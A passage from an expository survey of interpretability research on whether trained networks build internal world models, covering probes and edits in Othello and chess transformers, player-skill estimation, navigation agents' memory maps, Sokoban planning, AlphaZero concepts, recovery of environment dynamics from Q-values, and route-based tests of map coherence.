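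Another variant, DelFlank, removes trapped discs from the board and allows any move next to one of the player's own pieces. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal under the standard rules at the tenth move, and at most one after the twelfth. The researchers gave the network longer sequences that are legal in both games, which it would almost never have seen in training. Probes at the fifth layer classified 99% of squares correctly for the standard board but only 67% for the DelFlank board, so the network had dropped a distinction that training almost never rewarded.

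A third variant, Iago, keeps the standard rules but scrambles the names of the squares. The researchers rotated the network's internal representation of the board in one notation onto its representation in the other. The two then had a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The network's representation of the board therefore reflects the structure of the game and not just the tokens that name the squares.

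### Chess games between people

It remained unclear whether networks form such boards only when they learn from millions of random games. Karvonen reported that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their methods on the Othello-GPT trained on human games, and suspected that the human dataset was too small. The chess study used 16 million Lichess games, about 120 times as many as that dataset contained.

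The two chess networks, with 25 million and 50 million adjustable weights, produced legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the networks weren't just copying games from training. The larger network scored 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, roughly the level of a human rated 1300.

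The board probe was 99.6% accurate on the trained network and 74.7% accurate on an untrained one, but this gap understates the effect of training because so many squares are empty. Karvonen also computed a score for each kind of piece, with a maximum of 1, that penalises both missed pieces and false alarms. For the opponent's bishops, the probe scored 0.996 on the trained network and 0.480 on the untrained one.

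To test whether the network uses its internal board, Karvonen deleted a piece from that board in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. Without the edit, 40.5% of the moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece. The edit raised this to 92.0%.

Deleting a piece from the network's internal board made the network treat that square as empty, rather than only stopping it from moving that piece. The edited network's moves were legal on the altered board 92.0% of the time and on the original board only 85.4% of the time, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only with the piece gone, for instance because another piece moved onto the vacated square. The edits were imprecise, though. In an example that Karvonen shows, deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct on the internal board.

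Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reach a more negative conclusion. They trained 24 chess networks, some of them on Karvonen's 16 million games, and tested whether each was sound, meaning it never predicts an illegal move after a legal sequence. To find errors, they played against the networks and chose the legal moves that made an illegal reply most likely. None of the networks was sound. The standard network trained on the Lichess games made an illegal move in about 39% of the test games that began from openings in its training data, and in 86% of those that began with 60 random moves. A network can therefore play legally more than 99% of the time without having learned the rules in general.

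Balogh and Jelasity also found that the board their probes recovered had little connection with most of the networks' predictions. The Lichess network rarely made mistakes when they chose moves to confuse the probe, and only 19% of its illegal moves would have been legal on the recovered board. When the network's output was wrong, the probe usually still had the right position.

This can be reconciled with Karvonen's results, because these probes read the last layer and Karvonen mainly edited the middle ones. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in the smaller network, editing the fifth of its eight layers made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% without any edit. Both studies therefore suggest that the last layer's representation of the board has little influence on the move. The network appears to use the board in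 earlier layers and to have little further use for it by the last.

### Why predicting moves rewards estimating strength

The Othello models trained on random games had no players to learn about. When people play, their moves depend on their skill, so estimating a player's strength can help a model predict their moves. Chess players have ratings based on their results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them.

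Suppose that half the players in a dataset are weak and half are strong, and that in some position 60% of the weak players and 10% of the strong ones overlook a threat. A predictor with no information about the player should assign a 35% chance to this mistake, which gives an average log loss of 0.93 bits. With the player's strength as an input, the average loss could fall to 0.72 bits. The game record doesn't include the player's strength, but earlier moves are evidence of it. After one such mistake, the probability that the player is weak rises from 50% to 86%, and the predicted chance of a mistake in the next similar position rises from 35% to 53%.

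Positions like this are common in real games. Maia-2 is a transformer that predicts human moves from the position and the players' rating bands. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake for the lowest-rated players and the best move for higher-rated ones. Karvonen's network also predicts moves by players of different strengths, but its input doesn't include their ratings.

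### An estimate of the players' strength

Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its predictions were off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a crude guess would usually be close. Separating players below 1550 from those above 2050 was a clearer test. On the larger network, the probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the untrained version. For the smaller network, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%.

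The board probe was most accurate at the twelfth of sixteen layers, and the skill probe at the last. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates the player's strength in parallel with computing the position and some candidate moves, and that this estimate then influences the choice of move near the final layer.

To test whether the estimate affects the output, Karvonen computed a "skill" direction by contrasting activations from 2,000 games between strong players with activations from 2,000 games between weak ones. The table below shows how the networks scored against Stockfish when Karvonen added or subtracted this direction, counting a draw as half a win. Each figure comes from 5,000 games. Some games started from the normal position and others after 20 random moves.

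| Network and starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting skill made the network play far worse, but more than 98% of its moves remained legal, so the edit didn't simply break the network. Adding skill helped little from the normal starting position. Karvonen attributes this to the average rating in the training data, 1690, which was already above the network's own level and left little room for improvement.

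Karvonen argues that the network does poorly after 20 random moves because those moves look like the work of weak players, and it continues the game as such players would. The skill probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low-skill. Adding the skill direction restored much of the lost strength. The network could already play better moves, but it was trained to predict what people would do rather than to win.

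### Predicting a mistake without losing sight of the threat

When a network predicts a weak player's blunder, it may lack the information needed to find a better move, or it may have that information and not use it. Jiao and colleagues tested this with Maia-2 by holding the position fixed and changing only the players' ratings.

Probes trained on Maia-2 to detect 172 facts about a position, such as whether a certain piece is under threat, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly varied across the eleven rating bands. By itself this is weak evidence, because Maia-2 receives the board as input and a probe might recover such facts from almost any network. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers retrained only the network's final layer, which converts the activations into moves. On positions selected because Maia-2's prediction improves with rating, this raised the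 share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%.

When Jiao and colleagues trained the new final layer only on activations computed for the strongest players, it still found the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest ratings. The layer didn't need to learn a special way to interpret the activations for weak players, because the information needed for the better move was present in nearly the same form at both levels. A layer retrained on one type of threat usually did worse than the original on the others, so the new layers hadn't become better at chess in general.

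Maia-2 thus keeps information about the position separate from its prediction of what a given player will do with it. In its successor, Maia-3, the player's rating also affects which layers influence the predicted move. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied moves that attack the king and queen at once. When the rating was raised from 700 to 2500, the attention components that influenced these moves were on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper, out of eight layers.

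Both models are given the ratings, so they don't show that a network will infer a player's strength without being told. The evidence for that comes from Karvonen.

### Players or only the quality of their moves?

Karvonen's result may mean only that the network keeps a running score of how good the moves have been and continues at the same level. In that case, the score would be its only information about the player.

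The random starts fit this reading well. A program, not a weak player, picked those 20 moves at random, yet the probe classified nearly all of these games as low-skill. A network that represented the origins of games in more detail might treat random moves as a separate category, but Karvonen's probe could not have detected this because it had only two possible outputs.

An obvious test is to score each game with a strong chess program and check whether the network's activations predict the rating better than that score does, but Karvonen did not report this comparison. Karvonen also did not test whether the network has separate estimates for White and Black, as research on pairs of interacting automata would suggest.

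Even on the modest interpretation, the network has learned something about the source of its data. Its activations predict players' ratings from part of a single game, although the ratings were not in its input and depend on results in many other games. In the coin example, the count of heads minus tails was all an ideal forecaster needed to know about the factory. Similarly, if players differed only in how often they made mistakes, a running score of move quality might be all a chess predictor needed to know about them.

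Players also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, found that they could identify individual players from their mistakes alone. An ideal predictor of human moves would therefore need more than a score of each player's skill. Whether Karvonen's network has learned more than such a score is an open question.

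### How much moves reveal about individuals

The strongest evidence that moves can identify a player comes from a network trained for that purpose. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 63.7 million Lichess games by 16,181 people. It converts each game into a list of 512 numbers, and training brings the lists for one player's games closer together and moves those for different players' games further apart. To identify someone, the researchers averaged the lists for 100 of the person's games and looked for the closest match among averages from known players.

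Given whole games, the network identified the right player out of 2,844 candidates 98% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from openings, which players memorise and repeat. A simple comparison of each player's first five moves was 93% accurate. When the researchers removed everything before move 15, the simple method's accuracy fell to 24%, while the network still identified 86% of players whose games it had not been trained on.

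The network identified the right person 92.6% of the time among players rated close to 1900, who are about equally strong, so it wasn't relying on playing strength alone. It identified only 31% of leading online players from a pool of 2,157. These players were far stronger than anyone in its training data.

This network was trained to identify players, so its results show that moves contain identifying information, but not that a network trained to predict moves will learn it. The study of mistakes comes closer to answering that question. The researchers took a network that predicts the moves of players rated around 1900 and further trained a separate copy on the games of each of 400 people. On average, the copies predicted their own player's moves over four percentage points more accurately than the original did. The researchers could then identify an unknown player by finding which copy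 predicted that player's moves best. Given 100 games, this worked 98% of the time, although none of the networks had been trained to identify anyone. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues later repeated the test without the openings, accuracy fell to 55%.

Learning to predict a person's moves can therefore teach a network enough to tell that person from others. But the researchers had trained each network on thousands of games by one player, so the data was already separated by player. A network trained on everyone's games would have to learn to distinguish the players without that help, and doing so would improve its predictions only modestly. In *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), a method that adapts to a new player from 20 games improved prediction accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted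 Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century and raised accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. The gain may have been small partly because they froze the network and trained only one new input vector for each player.

Karvonen's network has less information to work with than any of these. It processes one game at a time, up to 1,023 characters, and carries nothing over to the next. A few mistakes are enough to suggest that a player is weak. Recognising a particular person from part of one game is much harder, and it helps the network predict moves only if the network has also learned that person's habits. The theory therefore predicts that such a network will learn to estimate strength long before it learns to recognise individuals.

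Broader traits might be easier to learn. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' network placed players who preferred the same first move close together in its map of playing styles, even when the researchers removed the openings. Sogliuzzo and colleagues compared the distributions of 16 players' moves and found that each player's games resembled that player's other games more than anyone else's. Several players from the same period also resembled one another, so part of what looks like personal style may come from changes in chess theory over the century. A network trained on games from many decades might therefore predict moves better if it could estimate when an undated game took place.

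## What agents trained by reward learn about their surroundings

A network that predicts chess moves can use any information that improves its predictions, including information about the players. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Knowing a fact about the environment helps the agent get more reward only if it changes what the agent should do. For example, if a robot crosses a room with a clock on the wall, a network that predicts the robot's camera images has to track the clock's hands. A robot rewarded for reaching the door can ignore them, unless the time affects what it should do, as it would if the door locked at noon.

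Many agents learn by estimating values. The Q-value of an action in some state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. An agent with accurate Q-values can act well by choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

Model-free training adjusts the Q-values, or the policy itself, directly from experience. A model-based agent also has a component that predicts the next state, which it can use to simulate actions before choosing one. Model-free training doesn't require this prediction, and accurate Q-values don't always contain enough information to make it. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward only at the exit. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, every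 square three steps from the exit has the value 0.9³, or about 0.73. A Q-value can therefore show that a move leads to one of these squares without showing which one.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained model-free agents to cross simulated copies of real houses without vision. At each step, the agent received the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to its starting point. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. Its memory was a list of 3,072 numbers with no special structure for maps.

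In houses not used in its training, the agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Its efficiency score, which compares its path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even when the researchers told it which way to turn. The agent almost never succeeded without memory, and its performance improved as its memory grew longer, up to about 1,000 steps.

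The agent had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on its memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last move had hit a wall. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. The baseline was guessing, which gives 50%, rather than an untrained network. A collision also leaves a trace in the input, because the agent's position changes less than it should, so this result alone is weak evidence of what training added.

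The researchers used better controls when they transplanted the memory. Once an agent had reached its goal, they copied its final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to use such memories and placed at the original starting point. The second agent scored 85.0% for efficiency, often taking shortcuts where the first had felt its way along walls. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 13 points less, and so did those that received the memory of an untrained network led along the same path. The 13 points therefore came from something the first agent had learned to store. The transplanted memory helped just as much on the way from the goal to the start, as one would expect of a map.

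Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory, covering places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap between the predicted and true plans averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's memory. When an agent had followed one wall, the plan often included a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The drawing network must have learned from other houses that walls often come in parallel pairs, so some of what it drew did not come from the agent's memory.

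The memory was also selective. The researchers recovered the agent's past positions less accurately when they were part of a detour that looped back on itself. Such detours don't matter for reaching the goal, just as the order of the tosses doesn't affect the ideal forecaster's predictions in the coin example.

Agents seem less likely to learn a map when there is an easier way to earn the reward. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes. It always succeeded in that house but never in a new one. Wijmans and colleagues gave agents a depth camera as well as all the information the blind agents received, but found no conclusive evidence of a decodable map. They suspect that sight makes simpler strategies possible.

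### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, but it has to work out what its moves will lead to.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free Sokoban agent whose network has three layers and runs three rounds of computation before each move. They define an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

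Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only one layer's 32 activations for that square. These probes did far better than probes that received the raw board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. In some games, the agent replaced a route that led into an obstacle with a longer one. They take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, though this part of their evidence consists of examples.

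When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, giving it more time to compute, the decoded plans predicted its later behaviour more accurately as the rounds went by. During training, the plans became decodable at about the time the agent began to solve extra levels when made to wait.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added vectors from the probes to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. The agent then solved the level by taking the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

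An agent could store a planned route without storing any general rule about what a push does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a rule in the weights of a network with the same design. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation for every square of the board. The paper found that 59 of them carry the plan. For example, a high activation for a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the plan channels.

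The weights between these channels extend the plan one square at a time. If a box is to move right, the weights copy the activation to the square on its right, where the next part of its route starts. The route grows forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can replace it. The weights thus encode where each push moves a box. This is part of a model of the game's dynamics, although training never required the network to predict the next state. It also goes beyond Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, which covers only states.

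Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of weights in four other networks that they trained independently. They also showed that the rule works beyond the boards used in training. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they multiplied these weights by 1.4.

The agent loses 0.1 reward for every step, so shorter routes are better, but the activations that encode its plan do not record a route's length. The agent usually takes a short route anyway, without having to compare lengths, because a short route is the first to connect a box to a target.

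### Chess concepts in a network that learned from its own games

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore continuations, and training adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the search's choices and the results of the games. The search has the rules of chess built in, so AlphaZero isn't model-free, but the network still has to learn what makes a position good.

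*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed the network's activations for concepts that people use to describe chess positions. Finding the position itself there would prove little, because it is in the network's input. Some of the concepts, such as king safety, were parts of the formula that Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate a position. The researchers wrote another 116, including whether a piece is pinned. They used linear probes with a penalty that limited how many activations each could use. As controls, they trained probes on the raw input and on random targets, and they repeated the measurements throughout AlphaZero's training.

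Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score. From 64,000 training steps on, they predicted it from the tenth of the network's twenty layers with an R² above 0.75. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and this became easier in later layers. The network therefore seems to look at least one move ahead without help from the search.

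Other concepts were hard or impossible to decode, especially ones about pawns. McGrath and colleagues note that their penalty may be the reason, because information about pawns is spread over many squares. The probe's most extreme errors included twelve positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out a capture in progress because its search will follow the exchange to the end, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it.

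McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on the network, and they state that their method measures only correlation. The network may, for instance, use something correlated with king safety rather than king safety itself.

Although people invented them, these concepts describe chess, not people, and any strong player benefits from noticing that a queen is in danger. Unlike Karvonen's network, AlphaZero had no reason to estimate players' ratings, because its training games had no human players. Human concepts don't cover everything it learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games have features that human games lack. It also describes new concepts extracted from the network, which four of the world's top grandmasters studied through example positions.

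### Recovering an environment from Q-values

A probe can find only what researchers think to look for. Letcher and colleagues took a different approach and calculated which environment would make an agent's Q-values correct. Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the value of the states it may lead to:

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · M_g(s′), where M_g(s′) = r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)

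The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. r_g(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′ under goal g, and V_g(s′) is the value of continuing from there, which can be computed from the agent's Q-values and policy. M_g(s′) is therefore the total worth of arriving in s′.

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, takes the environment as given and adjusts Q until the two sides agree. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, takes Q as given and adjusts P:

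1. Use the known rewards, Q-values and policy to calculate M_g(s′) for each goal and state.
2. Start with a guess for P.
3. For some state, action and goal, calculate the average worth of the next state according to the guess, and compare it with the agent's Q-value.
4. Change P to make the squared difference smaller, and repeat for other states, actions and goals.

The method needs no new data from the environment. Suppose that pressing a button takes a robot to room A, B or C with unknown probabilities. Under one goal, arriving in A is worth 1, in B 0.5 and in C 0, and the Q-value of pressing the button is 0.5. Several sets of probabilities fit this value. For example, the button might always lead to B, or lead to A and C half the time each. Under a second goal, arriving in B is worth 1 and arriving in A or C is worth 0, and the Q-value is 0.2, so the probability of B is 0.2. The first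 goal then gives P(A) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so A has a probability of 0.4 and C has the remaining 0.4.

The theory requires many reward functions because each goal contributes only one equation. If an action can lead at random to any state, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states. Letcher and colleagues prove that with four or more states, some environments cannot be identified from any single reward function, even given the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor.

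If each action always has the same result, one goal is usually enough, because the method only has to find the state whose value matches the Q-value. This fails when two states have the same value, such as squares equally far from the maze's exit. Adding a small random number to each state's reward removes such ties. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) had already shown that a fully trained value function encodes the environment's dynamics, and had discussed when the next state can be identified.

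The theorems by Richens and colleagues show how to recover an environment from an agent's choices alone, but the agent must be competent at long sequences of goals. P-learning works with simpler goals but requires access to the agent's Q-values.

### What a handful of goals was enough for

Letcher and colleagues first tested the method in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open squares. They judged each recovered model by training a new policy inside it for goals the original agent had not trained on.

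| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Result on new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Moves always work | 1 | optimal |
| Wind turns half of the moves by 90 degrees | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
| Four squares teleport the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

In the version with wind, the researchers built into the method the fact that a move can end only on the same square or a neighbouring one. This reduced the unknown probabilities for each move from 68 to 5, so four goals were about what the theory requires. The method had no such information in the teleporting version, where 20 goals were far fewer than the 68 in the guarantee.

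Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its states are continuous, and the guarantee for it assumes infinitely many goals. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on only four goals, each rewarding it for bringing the arm's fingertip close to a certain point. The agent's Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. This may be because Q-values add up rewards over many steps, so small errors can accumulate in the totals while the relation between one step and the next, which is all that P-learning uses, stays nearly correct. The small error is also less impressive than it looks because the recovered model started from the guess that a single step changes almost nothing, which is already close to the truth for a short step.

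Planning is a harder test, because small errors build up over many steps. The researchers trained new policies inside the recovered model for three goals: a fingertip position twice as far from the centre as any in the original agent's training, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. All three policies were nearly optimal in the real simulator, although no training goal had rewarded the original agent for its speed.

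The agent's input included the speeds of its joints, which affect where the fingertip goes next. Two arms in the same position but moving in opposite directions have different chances of reaching a given point, so their Q-values for that point must differ. Rewards for position therefore encourage the agent to learn how its actions change its speed. But the agent itself couldn't pursue a speed goal, so the researchers had to extract the model and train a new policy in it.

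MountainCar, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, gave a similar result. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent with four positions as its goals and another with four speeds. The models they recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. This suggests that different goals can teach an agent much the same thing about its environment. It also suggests that the two models share a source of error, which may be the recovery method rather than the agents.

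Across 42 network sizes in Reacher, agents that earned more reward had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and error. But agents can earn high reward with an inaccurate model, even when they are built to have one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three such systems on Reacher and two other simple control tasks. They compared each system's predictions of its own future internal states with the states it computed from what actually happened. Two of the systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. When the systems learned from images, probes recovered positions well but speeds much less accurately. Letcher and colleagues' agent received its speeds directly, which may partly explain the different results. Gonzalez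 Laiz and Schneider suggest that some of the missing information may be in the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate values, and P-learning does find such information in value estimates.

### No evidence of knowledge beyond the environment

All the knowledge found in these studies concerns the environment in which the agent acts: the walls of a house, the effect of pushing a box, the threats on a chessboard or the motion of an arm. The researchers didn't test whether agents also learned about the computer that ran the simulation, the people who chose the reward, or the world outside, so their results don't rule it out. But the reward in these simulations depends only on what happens inside them, so knowing about anything else would not have helped an agent earn more. This reasoning is weaker for physical systems, since artificial evolution has produced circuits that exploit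 features of their physical surroundings.

What an agent learns also depends on what the developers include in its environment. If an agent is rewarded for bargaining with people or recommending videos to them, its environment includes those people. Their habits affect which actions earn reward, so learning about them helps the agent, just as learning about walls helped the blind agent.

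## Tests that change the task or the environment

The experiments described so far mostly test a network on the task it was trained for, in conditions close to those of its training. A network can do well on such tests using information that is useless elsewhere, just as a bus passenger can recognise every stop on the way to work but not know how to get home if the bus breaks down. To find out whether a network's information is reusable, researchers have to change its task or its environment.

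### A street map drawn from a network's directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north" or "southwest". The transformers never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and the streets between them. One learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

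All three networks did well on tests of whether they had learned the streets. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were drivable. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that a network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever a route allowed. When a route included an impossible turn, they added the new street that made as much as possible of the remaining route drivable. For the network trained on random walks, the resulting map had streets that didn't lead in their labeled direction, such as a "northwest" street heading east, and many that would need flyovers to cross other streets.

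A network with a correct map might still produce a messy drawing if it occasionally output the wrong direction. To test this, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random slips. However, the drawing made from the network's routes shows what streets those routes would require, not a map stored inside the network.

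### Two routes to the same corner

Checking only the next step can make a network look much better than it is. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. The flaw shows only in longer sequences, when the program keeps adding discs to a full column.

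The researchers based a better test on a theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode. In a system with finitely many states and no redundant ones, two states differ exactly when some sequence of steps is possible from one but not from the other. Two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination can therefore be continued in the same ways. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both.

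For each pair of such routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network allowed after one route, meaning that it gave every turn a probability above 1%, and checked whether it also allowed them after the other. A single disagreement counted as a failure. The network trained on shortest routes passed 10% of the time, and the one trained with simulated traffic passed 5%. The network trained on random walks passed 50% of the time, but it would have scored 100% if the researchers had checked only the next turn.

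In a second test, the two routes ended in different places, and the network had to identify the continuations possible from only one of them. The network trained on random walks identified essentially all of these continuations, while the other two networks identified 20% and 24%.

### Forced detours

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks could recover from a wrong turn, as a driver with a map can. While a network generated a route, they sometimes replaced its next turn with another legal one picked at random, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

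| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained with simulated traffic | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of them would include one. About the same share of routes failed, which suggests that this network hardly ever recovered from a detour.

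The random walks used to train one network took taxis to many places that didn't help them reach their destinations. That network also had about 30 times as many training routes as the network trained on shortest routes, and many more adjustable weights. But size and the number of routes can't fully explain how the networks performed on detours, because the network trained with simulated traffic was just as large as the random-walk network, had over ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network, and did even worse on detours than the shortest-route network.

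Vafa and colleagues found a similar result in Othello when they replaced some of the moves made by two versions of Othello-GPT with other legal ones. With a 10% chance of replacement, the version trained on random games produced valid games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the version trained on championship games. When different openings led to the same board, the first version treated them alike in 98% of cases, and the second almost never did. Vafa gives a likely reason in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*: random players make all the possible moves, including bad ones that champions avoid.

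So a narrow model can acquire a nearly complete and robust model of its environment's rules. Richens and Everitt's theorem required an agent to do well after many different changes, and varied training data similarly makes it harder for a model to succeed with methods that work only on familiar paths. Such methods are more likely to succeed on data from experts, because experts keep to a small part of what is possible.

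### Testing what a network carries over to a new task

Detours change the environment but not the task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) changed the task. They retrained networks on very small sets of examples and looked at how the networks generalised. Many rules can fit so few examples, so the one a network adopts reveals its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when it has little data.

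The method starts with a proposed description of the hidden state, φ(x), such as the board that results from a list of moves x. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and retrain the network on a few labelled inputs. They then record its predictions for other inputs and repeat the process with new random labels. If the network generalises by state, it should treat inputs with the same state alike and inputs with different states independently. Two scores measure this:

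R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Here m(x) is the retrained network's prediction for x, and the probabilities are averages over many retrainings and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often the network makes the same prediction for two inputs with the same state, and D-IB measures how often it makes different predictions for two inputs with different states.

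In this example, a counter starts on the first of three positions in a row. R moves it one place right, and L moves it one place left. The sequences R and RRL both end on position 2, and RR ends on position 3. The table shows what two imaginary networks might predict after four retrainings.

| Sequence | Final position | Network that generalises by position | Network that generalises by the last step |
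|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| RRL | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| RR | 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

For the network that generalises by position, R and RRL always get the same prediction, so R-IB is 1. The prediction for RR matches each of the others half the time, so D-IB is 0.5. That is the best possible value on average, because two random labels agree half the time.

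For the network that generalises by the last step, R and RRL agree only half the time, so R-IB is 0.5, no better than chance. R and RR always agree, although they end in different places, and RRL and RR agree half the time. The average agreement for these last two pairs is 0.75, so D-IB is 0.25.

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first network then scores 1 on both, while the second scores 0 for R-IB and 0.5 for D-IB. A network needs to do well on both, because one that always gave the same answer would score 1 for R-IB and 0 for D-IB.

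The researchers ran this test on networks that had learned to predict legal moves along a line of five positions. They retrained each network 100 times, using 100 examples each time. The transformer always predicted legal moves before retraining, but it scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An untrained transformer scored 0.27 and 0.74, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the designs did better on shorter lines.

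### Enough of the board to list the legal moves

A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games had an R-IB of 0.70, about the same as an untrained transformer's 0.71. Its D-IB was 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the untrained transformer, so it was more likely to treat different boards as the same.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the model was grouping boards by their legal moves, which can be the same for different boards. D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. The other four designs they tested showed the same pattern. They also retrained a network with a different design, Mamba, to output the whole board. The boards it produced often had errors, but their legal moves often matched those of the true board exactly.

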